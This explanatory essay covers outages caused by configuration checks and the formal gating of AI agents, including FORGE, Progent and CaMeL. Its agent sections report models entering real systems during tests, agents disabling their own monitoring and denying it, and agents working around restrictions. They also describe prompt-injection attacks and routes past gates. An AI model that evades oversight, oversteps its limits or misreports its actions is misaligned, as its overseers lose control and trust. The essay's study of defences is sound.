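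Google's outage on June 12, 2025 also started with data that a program couldn't handle. The program, Service Control, helps check whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within the customer's usage quota. Ventrata, a travel-booking company whose checkout stopped working that day, reprinted Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. The code could not handle blank fields, but it ran only if a policy used the new check, and no policy did yet. Two weeks later, someone added a policy that mistakenly contained blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

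Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In some large regions, many copies of Service Control then restarted at once and overloaded the database they depended on. The worst-hit region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

A check can also fail by letting through a command it should block, which is how Facebook's outage on October 4, 2021 began. Facebook explained the next day that staff were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the company's private network between its data centers. They issued a command to find out how much capacity was available, but it disconnected every data center instead. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but it had a bug. Facebook didn't describe the bug, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool misread the command or never finished checking it.

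An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell browsers where to find its sites, stop advertising their own location if they can't reach a data center, since that usually means their connection is faulty. This rule makes sense when one location has a problem, but the whole backbone was down, so all the servers stopped advertising and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

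### Code in stages, policy data all at once

Cloudflare had two outages within three weeks. In both, as the company acknowledges, a configuration change reached the whole network within seconds. Their timing alone doesn't prove that Cloudflare had become less reliable, because clusters of accidents are normal. Surfing Complexity points out that if 12 independent accidents fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 1 in 18,600.

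Cloudflare releases new program code in stages. It runs the code first on its employees' traffic, then on that of free customers, and then on a growing share of the rest. If anything looks wrong, Cloudflare's systems automatically roll the code back. Configuration changes went through none of these stages, although a new rule or setting can change what the program does as much as new code can.

Google's outage shows why releasing only the code in stages isn't enough. The new code passed in every region, but the faulty lines never ran because the data that would trigger them didn't exist yet. A staged release tests new code with old data. If the new data then arrives everywhere at once, every machine runs the code with that data for the first time simultaneously.

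The security company CrowdStrike had the same gap in July 2024, when an update to its software crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike (2024), the program's code went through several kinds of tests and a staged rollout that started inside the company, but the detection rules were sent out separately as data files. *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (CrowdStrike, 2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 input fields, for which the code that ran the rules supplied too few inputs. The company says in its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) that it has since added deployment stages and acceptance checks for rule files.

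Facebook's case fits this pattern less well because the trigger was a command rather than policy data, but the command also took effect on the whole backbone at once.

Security companies had a good reason to send rules out fast, because once attackers start to use a new flaw, customers are exposed until a rule arrives. In May 2019, Cloudflare quickly protected its customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint this way. Two months later, one of its WAF rules contained a search pattern so inefficient that it used up the processors on servers across the network (Cloudflare, 2019). Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) notes that Cloudflare's procedures let even non-emergency rules like this one skip the staged rollout. Switching off a test tool in December 2025 wasn't urgent either, and Cloudflare now says that near-instant changes are rarely necessary.

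Releasing a change in stages can greatly reduce the damage. If Cloudflare had sent the December setting to 1 percent of its servers and withdrawn it automatically when the alerts went off three minutes later, about 1/800 as many requests would have failed. With fewer errors the alerts might have come later, but even if the fault had lasted the full 25 minutes, the damage would have been a hundredth of what it was.

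An outage in February 2026 is a real example, although it involved customers' internet addresses rather than a security rule. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task that was meant to delete only the blocks of addresses that customers had asked Cloudflare to remove. The task sent its request with an empty value, which the receiving program treated as a request for all blocks, so the task started to delete every customer's addresses. It deleted them gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline.

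Cloudflare had written the cleanup task as part of its effort to make changes safer, but its tests had covered customers' actions and not what the task would do by itself. Tuber and Trumic plan to add a circuit breaker, an automatic limit that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. It could work without detecting the bug itself, because deleting a quarter of all customers' address blocks in an hour is suspicious whatever the reason.

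In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare reports that it has finished the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. A new system called Snapstone now releases most internal configuration changes in stages and reverses them if errors rise. Urgent rules remain difficult because a rule that takes an hour to reach every server leaves some customers exposed for up to an hour. A company may reasonably use a faster schedule for emergencies, as long as it doesn't start using that schedule for everything.

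### Failing open and failing closed

When a check breaks, the system around it has to either let the request through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Suppose a gate handles 10 million calls a day and hits an internal error on one in 100,000, or 100 calls a day. If the gate fails open, those 100 calls run unchecked, and if it fails closed, it refuses them all, including any the policy permits.

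Suppose also that the policy forbids 1 percent of calls and that errors occur at random. The table compares an ordinary day to a crash that disables the gate for 25 minutes, the length of Cloudflare's December outage.

| | Calls affected | Forbidden calls let through if the gate fails open | Permitted calls refused if it fails closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 25-minute crash | about 174,000 | about 1,740 | about 172,000 |

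The crash affects as many calls as nearly five years of ordinary errors, so a team that plans only for occasional errors is not prepared for a crash, which is the larger problem.

Which choice is better depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the share of affected calls that the policy forbids, H the harm from letting one of those through, and D the cost of refusing a permitted call. Failing closed is better on average if

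pH > (1 − p)D.

With p at 1 percent, the harm has to be more than 99 times the cost of a refusal. A refund gate easily meets that condition if a wrong refusal costs a dollar of staff time and a wrong refund costs $800. A filter that keeps bots off a news site probably doesn't, since one more bot reading an article does almost no harm.

Errors aren't always random, though. An attacker who finds a request that breaks the check can send it as often as they like. Nearly all the affected calls may then be forbidden ones, and a gate that fails open will let them through. Most of the WAFs in the WAFFLED tests had a version of this weakness, since they forwarded malformed requests that they couldn't parse.

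A programmer can also choose between failing open and failing closed without realizing it. Cloudflare's old proxy kept running in November but assigned a score of zero, which meant "bot", so it failed closed for customers who blocked bots. If the default score had meant "human", the same error would have let in every bot. In the NOMOS gate, a missing fact likewise makes one type of rule allow a call and the other type block it.

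### What Cloudflare gave up

After the December outage, Cloudflare promised to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in all critical systems that carry customers' traffic. If a configuration file is corrupt or too large, the software now has to log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic on without scoring it.

In the version Cloudflare completed in 2026, a service first tries to use the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, the service fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service. For example, the bot module would now reject an unreadable file and keep the old one. If it had no old file, it would let the traffic through.

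This is a sensible choice for bot scores, but failing open is riskier for a WAF. If the WAF had failed open on December 5, the affected websites would have stayed up, but without Cloudflare's managed rules for 25 minutes, in the same week that attackers were looking for sites with the React flaw. Sites that had already fixed the flaw would have lost little, but for the rest, a break-in could have been far worse than a short outage. Cloudflare often can't know which kind of site it is protecting, so its plan to let customers of some services choose whether to fail open or closed makes sense.

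Failing open also makes a failure harder to notice, because an unchecked request returns a normal page instead of the error pages that set off Cloudflare's alerts within three minutes. A company that chooses to fail open therefore needs a separate alarm that counts unchecked requests. It can also send a harmless request that the layer must refuse, say once a minute, and raise the alarm if the request gets through.

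The "fail stale" option has drawbacks too. Yesterday's list of bot traits is nearly as good as today's, but yesterday's access list may still include an employee who was dismissed this morning. Failing stale also works only if the software can recognize bad data. The December setting was valid and the fault was in the code that acted on it, so a check on the data would have accepted it. Staged rollout protects better against that kind of fault.

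Google has also promised to make Service Control fail open, so that it keeps serving requests when a check breaks. This does little harm for quotas, since a customer might briefly use more than their share. It would be reckless for authorization, where failing open could give strangers access to a company's data. Google plans to split the program into isolated parts, which would allow some checks to fail open and others to fail closed, but it doesn't specify in its report which parts will fail closed.

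Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed in November. Most people who tried to log in to their company's applications got an error page, and nobody whose login failed reached the application. People who had already logged in could keep working.

### Locked out of the repair

An enforcement layer that fails closed can also lock out the people who have to fix it. Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the network, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their diagnostic tools. The company sent people to the data centers, where it had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify. Facebook concluded that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

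At Cloudflare, access controls kept staff from the tools they needed during both outages. In November, Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, also went down. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, so customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings to get around the fault.

Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practiced using them in April 2026. Before that, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a few tools. Wider emergency access shortens outages, but each backup is another route past the normal checks, which an attacker could use even when there is no outage. Alerting several people whenever someone uses a backup would reduce this risk without slowing repairs.

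### Test environments for AI agents

A wrong setting can be harder to detect than a crash, because everything else keeps working. Capital One's firewall ran with a bad configuration until an outsider found it, and in 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with its test environments for AI agents.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run on machines with no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with the partner that built the test environments left the machines connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which dated from January, so open connections had gone unnoticed for months.

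The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. That was false, and it didn't forbid them from using the internet. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to write such limits as instructions and to list which systems are in scope. That should help, but a model can still disobey a prompt, as Baracaldo's deleted database shows.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It withdrew that judgment in September, after a closer look suggested that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. But Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both findings can be true. The models' judgment mattered only because the barrier was missing, since a working one would have stopped them whatever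 they believed about their surroundings.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. When the company examined its test environments, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. It now requires an isolation check before every cybersecurity test and monitoring that can stop a test in progress.

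Checking before each test takes less work than looking for the damage afterwards. A short program inside the environment can try to contact an outside address and stop the test from starting if it gets an answer. To look for the damage afterwards, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs. That review missed the fourth case, and Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts.

An agent can also change the settings of the layer that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof must therefore cover its configuration and alerts as well as its code. An agent that maintains a company's software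 needs permission to edit many files, but it should not be able to edit those that control its own enforcement layer.

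## What formal gating of AI agents can guarantee

Several research groups have built gates for AI agents that come with a mathematical guarantee. Each guarantee is a theorem, so it holds without exception when its assumptions are true, but it covers only what the theorem states.

### The theorem

Let t be the history of a system so far, meaning the sequence of the agent's tool calls, their results and the user's messages. Let P, the policy, be the set of histories that the rules permit. When the agent proposes an action a, the gate lets it run only if the longer history, ta, is also in P. The theorem then says:

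if M, O, I and C hold, every history the system produces is in P.

The letters stand for four assumptions:

- M (mediation): every action that the policy restricts reaches the gate before it takes effect.
- O (observation): the gate's record of events is accurate and includes everything the rules refer to.
- I (integrity): the agent cannot alter the gate, the policy or the record, and an action that the gate refuses does not run.
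- C (control): events that the gate cannot stop, such as an incoming email, never break the policy by themselves.

The proof is by induction. The history starts empty, so it breaks no rule and is in P. If the history so far is in P, the next event is either one the gate checks, in which case the longer history is also in P, or one the gate can't stop, which is harmless by assumption C. So no event can take the history out of P.

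Suppose P requires that the refunds on an order total no more than its price. A customer paid $320 for a coffee machine and has already received a $200 refund. A second refund of $200 would bring the total to $400, so the gate refuses it, regardless of how the customer words the request or what the agent believes.

The theorem assumes three of the five conditions for preventing harm: coverage, a correct reading of each action, and a working check. It does not establish the other two, that P matches what the shop wanted and is still up to date, because P is given.

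### What watching and blocking can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that if a monitor can only watch a program's steps and stop the program, it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run obeys such a rule depends on that run alone. A run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation.

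One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to track whether the program has read a file. It allows every step until the program reads one, and everything except sending after that.

A monitor can't enforce a rule that everyone who pays gets served. However long a customer has waited, the service could still arrive, so there is never a step at which the rule has been broken. Similarly, a gate can stop the shop's agent from paying a refund twice, but it can't make the agent pay a refund that the shop owes.

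Adding a deadline doesn't solve this. If the shop must pay within 14 days, any violation happens at a definite moment, so the rule is a safety property. But the violation occurs because time passes, which no gate can stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) built this into the theory by separating the events a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a three-minute ban on logins after a failed attempt, because it observes the failure and the clock and controls the login, but it can't enforce a rule that every request must be delivered within three minutes.

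Basin and colleagues also show that when a machine with a fixed number of states can check a policy, a program can decide whether the policy is enforceable and, if so, build the monitor. They prove that no program can always decide enforceability for a richer class of policies.

An agent's gate can observe but not block many of the events that affect whether its rules hold. Suppose an account must never fall below $1,000, and both the agent and the landlord's direct debit draw on it. With $1,500 in the account, the gate lets the agent pay a $400 bill. The landlord then collects $300 in rent, and the balance drops to $800. To prevent this, the gate would have to enforce a stricter rule that reserves money for the rent.

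As Schneider points out, blocking more actions never violates a safety property, so a gate that refuses everything satisfies every safety policy. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will be useful. Basin and colleagues list a separate requirement, transparency, which means the monitor must not stop a run that complies with the policy. A transparent gate can still refuse what the user wants if the policy is too strict.

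A gate also needs a sufficient record of earlier actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that ordinary access control judges each call separately. If an agent is allowed to read a database and to send email, such control can't stop it from emailing out what it has just read. In the paper's hardest example, a bank's advisory agent asks its trading agent for help, and together they carry information across a barrier that neither is allowed to breach. A gate that records only one of the two agents can't detect this. The paper is conceptual, reports no experiments and comes partly from a vendor, but Schneider's framework supports the point, since many safety properties depend on earlier steps.

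### Why information flow is harder

"Do not reveal the secret" is not a safety property, because whether a run reveals the secret depends on what would have happened in other runs. A monitor observes only one run. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file about layoffs and then books a meeting room for 40 people. The booking reveals nothing if the agent would have booked the same room whatever the file contained. But if it chose a room to fit the number of people losing their jobs, anyone who sees the booking can work out that number. The gate observes the same booking in both cases, so it cannot tell whether the agent revealed the number.

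Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that they can check, such as no messages after reading a file. This rule blocks many harmless messages. It prevents leaks only if its definition of a message covers every way of sending information, and the definition probably omits room bookings. Schneider warned that some ways to send messages may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

FORGE, the gate by Palumbo and colleagues, uses a more precise substitute. It keeps a graph of events, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. It draws an arrow from everything in a language model's context to the model's output, since nobody can tell which parts of the context the model used. Two labels then spread along the arrows, one for untrusted content and one for sensitive data. A rule blocks any email to an outsider that carries both labels.

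If an agent obeys a planted instruction and tries to email an internal file to an attacker, the email has arrows from both the planted text and the file, so FORGE refuses it. FORGE may miss a leak if an arrow is missing, while an extra arrow can only cause an unnecessary refusal.

### Whether a permission can ever leak

The theorem assumes a fixed policy, but in many systems users can pass permissions on to each other. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modeled such a system as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and permissions in the cells. Commands change the table under certain conditions. For example, the owner of a file may give someone else permission to read it. They asked whether any sequence of commands could ever put a particular permission in a cell that didn't have it.

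They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The commands are simple, but together they can imitate any computer program, with the table as its memory. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could also predict whether any program will ever stop, which Turing had proved impossible.

Despite this result, a gate can still decide a single request just by looking up a cell. Harrison and colleagues also stress that the result doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system, or an algorithm for a class of systems. They give such an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admit these systems are "not terribly realistic".

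In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected two errors in the original paper, one in the proof of how hard the restricted case is and the other in an argument that connects two versions of the question. The main result stands, and they also proved it for the version they think Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had in mind, which asks whether a permission can appear where it was absent at the start.

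The result matters for agents that can create other agents, give them permissions or edit their own rules. A designer who wants to prove limits on such a system should keep those powers few and simple. If the agent can't change any permissions, the designer has no permission changes to predict.

### What verification has delivered

The best evidence that formal methods work on real policies comes from Amazon. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates a cloud access policy into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. An administrator can ask, for instance, whether the policy lets anyone outside the company read a folder. The solver either finds such a request that the policy would allow or proves that there is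 none. This check covers every possible request, including those that nobody thought to put in a test suite.

Amazon has since scaled this up to about a billion solver queries a day, but someone still has to choose the right question. The method works best for questions that apply to nearly every customer, such as whether a storage folder is open to the whole internet. That check wouldn't have exposed Capital One's mistake, because the bank had opened its storage to its own firewall, not to the public.

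The company has also verified policy engines, the programs that evaluate the rules. *Cedar* (2024) introduces the language used in the refund gate. Its developers modeled the language in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved important properties of the design. They also kept the language simple enough to translate exactly into logic, so a tool can prove, for example, that a reorganized set of rules grants the same permissions as the old one.

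According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine that customers use is a separate program written in Rust. The team didn't want to run the Lean model in production because Lean is new, has few experienced developers and lacks many useful libraries. They check the Rust engine against the model by running both on randomly generated inputs and comparing the answers. Where there is no Lean model, they test the Rust code directly by checking whether its output has the properties it should.

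Work on the model and its proofs exposed four bugs, all connected with the validator. The random tests exposed 21 more in various components. Even with proofs of its design, the team still had many bugs to find in the program it shipped. The two methods covered different code, so the counts are not evidence that testing is better than proof.

Amazon was similarly careful when it replaced the authorization engine for its whole cloud with a verified one. It first spent months running more than a quadrillion tests, according to *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!* (Rungta, 2024). Customers had built their systems around the old engine's behavior, and a proof that the new engine meets its specification doesn't guarantee that it will answer every request as the old one did.

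Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. They found 16 and traced them to false assumptions, mostly at the interfaces between verified and unverified code. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The same pattern seems likely for gates. A verified engine will still enforce the shop's "less than 500" rule as written, and if the gateway passes it the wrong field, it will apply the rule to the wrong value.

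### FORGE

FORGE's guarantee is close to the theorem above and rests on similar assumptions. Palumbo and colleagues get coverage by wrapping common web-request libraries and the functions an agent framework uses to call tools. Code that opens a network connection another way bypasses the monitor.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, the FORGE paper compares two policies with a simpler defense, in which a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use. The information-flow policy, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, refuses any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. FORGE's own policy checks individual arguments, so it can allow a payment after the agent has read a suspicious document if the user named the recipient. In every run in the table, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

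| Gate | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks that took effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because AgentDojo scores one of its Slack attacks as a success if the agent merely attempts it. With FORGE's own policy, 43 of 4,745 attacks counted as successes. In 33, FORGE blocked every harmful call. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which is text and never reaches the gate. So the theorem held in every case, and the ten attacks that worked were outside its scope.

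Without the repeated request, three attacks resulted in a forbidden booking. The user wanted a hotel below a certain price on certain dates, and the attacker asked for the most expensive hotel on the same dates. FORGE's policy had no rule about price, so it allowed the reservation.

The two FORGE policies in the table stop about equally many attacks, but the agent completes almost twice as many tasks with the more precise one, which checks individual arguments. Even with that policy, it completes about a quarter fewer tasks than with no gate.

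On τ²-bench, where an agent that breaks the policy usually fails the task anyway, the gate didn't have this drawback. Palumbo and colleagues tested three then-frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the gate, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 63.0 to 77.5 percent on the airline tasks, while Gemini's score fell slightly. The check typically took less than a millisecond.

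Those airline rules were written by hand. When the researchers had a language model translate the airline's policy five times, every version matched the verdicts of a model acting as judge on all the decisions recorded during development. On new tasks, the five versions had success rates of 67 to 100 percent, compared with 100 percent for the handwritten rules. Seven of the eight failures occurred because the rules blocked the same legitimate cancellation. The translated rules required a reason from every customer, or a confirmation in the latest message, although the airline requires a reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance. FORGE's guarantee applied to all five versions, including the one with a 67 percent success rate.

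### Progent

A fixed policy has trouble with open-ended requests. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody knows which tools the agent will need until it reads the email. The listed tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, but one of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. Both the legitimate need for new permissions and the attack come from text the agent reads.

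Progent has a language model write an initial policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver compares each proposal with the current policy. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ allows nothing that P didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise P′ needs approval. Between approvals, then,

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

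Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It also avoids the problem that Harrison and colleagues raised, because the solver only has to compare two policies, not predict all future ones. The guarantee depends on the initial policy, which a model wrote, and on whoever approves the expansions.

With Progent, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB. However, to simulate a careless user, the system in these tests automatically approved every expansion of permissions, so monotonic confinement gave no protection. The results therefore measure how well the model writes policies. The initial policy without updates reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 percent.

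When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a user would have far fewer prompts to read than with most coding agents. But a reviewer in an experiment about attacks is more alert than someone at work, and Citigroup's trader clicked through two warnings in a row.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent causes little or no loss of useful work, but in the small rerun by Yu and colleagues, the agent completed noticeably fewer ordinary banking tasks with it.

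*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections to Progent. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, it doesn't cover attacks on the agent's text output, and a malicious tool result may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver check answers the last objection only if somebody reviews the expansions. Shi and colleagues accept the other two. They also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into choosing the attacker's product.

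### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model writes a complete program from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted data. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails and documents when the program needs it. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

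An attacker's text therefore can't add a step to the program, but it can still change a value. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the meeting notes, someone who can edit the notes can insert their own address. Preventing this requires a policy on where addresses may come from. Like Progent, CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is honest.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantee in force, while an agent with no defense completed 84 percent. This loss is much smaller than FORGE's, but the two systems were tested with different models and setups. CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, whereas FORGE and Progent sit between an existing agent and its tools.

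Another potential advantage of a complete program is that its code can be analyzed before it runs. Schneider's limits apply to monitors that observe one run, not to tools that analyze code to learn about all of a program's possible runs. Such a tool could in principle prove that a secret has no effect on what a program sends out, which no monitor can do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL can't yet benefit from this because its programs are written in a subset of Python, which lets variables change type, jumps to other code when an error occurs and allows programs to inspect themselves. These features make the code hard to analyze in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. A stricter language would help, if models can write plans in it as well as in Python.

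### One call in 10,000

Suppose a gate blocks all but one in 10,000 of the harmful calls an agent might make. If the agent tries 50,000 different harmful calls, about five get through. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent.

Repeating a call that a deterministic gate has refused doesn't help an agent, but trying another route does. If the agent tries ten routes to each of the 50,000 goals, and each route has the same small chance of not being covered by the gate, it reaches about 50 goals. An agent that uses each refusal to choose its next route would probably do better. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they had in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

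Palumbo and colleagues had to close a gap of this kind in their own policy. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, FORGE finds the largest file in the listing and allows the agent to delete only that one. But after the deletion, the agent could list the files again and delete the next largest. The policy now refuses a deletion if any listing in the agent's context shows a different file as the largest.

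A theorem avoids this problem of scale when its assumptions hold, because an attack it rules out never succeeds, even in 50,000 attempts. Tests can't guarantee this. If no attack succeeds in 300 independent trials, the true success rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean about 500 successes in 50,000 attempts. A proof is therefore most valuable for agents that act very often. The remaining risk comes from calls that bypass the gate or that the policy wrongly permits.

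A company can limit that risk without finding the gaps. If each of the 50 successful calls pays out $800, the shop loses $40,000. If the agent can draw only on an account that never holds more than $10,000, and nobody refills it without looking at the payments, the shop can't lose more than $10,000 by any route.

### Whether anyone can finish the specification

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees of this kind for AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they propose a system with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification in that model. They argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for powerful systems, because nobody can test every situation.

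Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* they propose agents that can do less. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the strictest pattern, the agent only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results.

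Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear most happen in a physical world too complex to model or measure precisely. On this view, nobody can write a complete specification, and a proof based on an incomplete one gives false confidence.

The disagreement is mostly about how much of the world a specification has to describe. A gate can guarantee "No refund above $500" by checking one field of one tool call, without a model of customers or the physical world. "Do not help anyone commit fraud" depends on what people intend and what they do later, which no field contains, so Dickson's objection applies in full.

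Much of what companies want from a gate falls between these examples, and there the evidence supports Dickson more than the formal guarantees suggest. Specialists wrote FORGE's hotel-booking policy knowing which benchmark they would use, and they still left out the price. NOMOS produced no rules for some sections of a policy only a few pages long. Unlike unknowable physics, the missing requirements were available in the user's request or the company's own document, but the people and models writing the rules overlooked them or had no way to express them.

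But an incomplete specification is still useful if nobody claims that it guarantees more than it covers. A cap on refunds limits how much a fraudster can take, even if the specification doesn't define fraud. The restricted agents of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work for the same reason, since it is much easier to list everything an agent can do when it has only five actions. The argument for provable constraints is therefore strongest for agents with narrow jobs, and for a few hard limits on agents with broad ones.

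### What cheaper proofs change

Machine-checked proofs used to take experts years, so developers verified small, critical parts and tested the rest. Language models can now write long proofs, which greatly reduces the work involved. A computer checks each proof and accepts only valid steps, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

If proofs took less work, developers could prove some of the theorem's assumptions. Amazon compares Cedar's Rust engine with its Lean model on random inputs, but a proof that the two always agree would cover every input. Developers could also prove that a gate and a payment service interpret every message the same way, or that every tool call in an agent framework goes through the check. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in this kind of connecting code.

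A proof would still depend on some assumptions. A proof about an agent framework doesn't cover a server with its own copy of the payment key, unless the proof includes that server. Other companies run many of the tools that agents use and can change them without notice, so a proof about today's version may not apply next month. If the proofs take little enough time and computing power, a company could rerun them after every change, as it does with tests.

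Proofs that take little work to produce can make P easier to review, though they can't show that P is the right policy. Schneider suggested deriving consequences from a formal rule and comparing them with what the rule's writers wanted. A model could do this at scale by searching for surprising requests that the rules allow and showing them to the people responsible. It could also prove that 200 detailed rules together guarantee ten short statements, such as "no customer receives more than they paid". The shop's managers could then read ten statements instead of 200 rules, though they would still have to notice if an important statement was missing.
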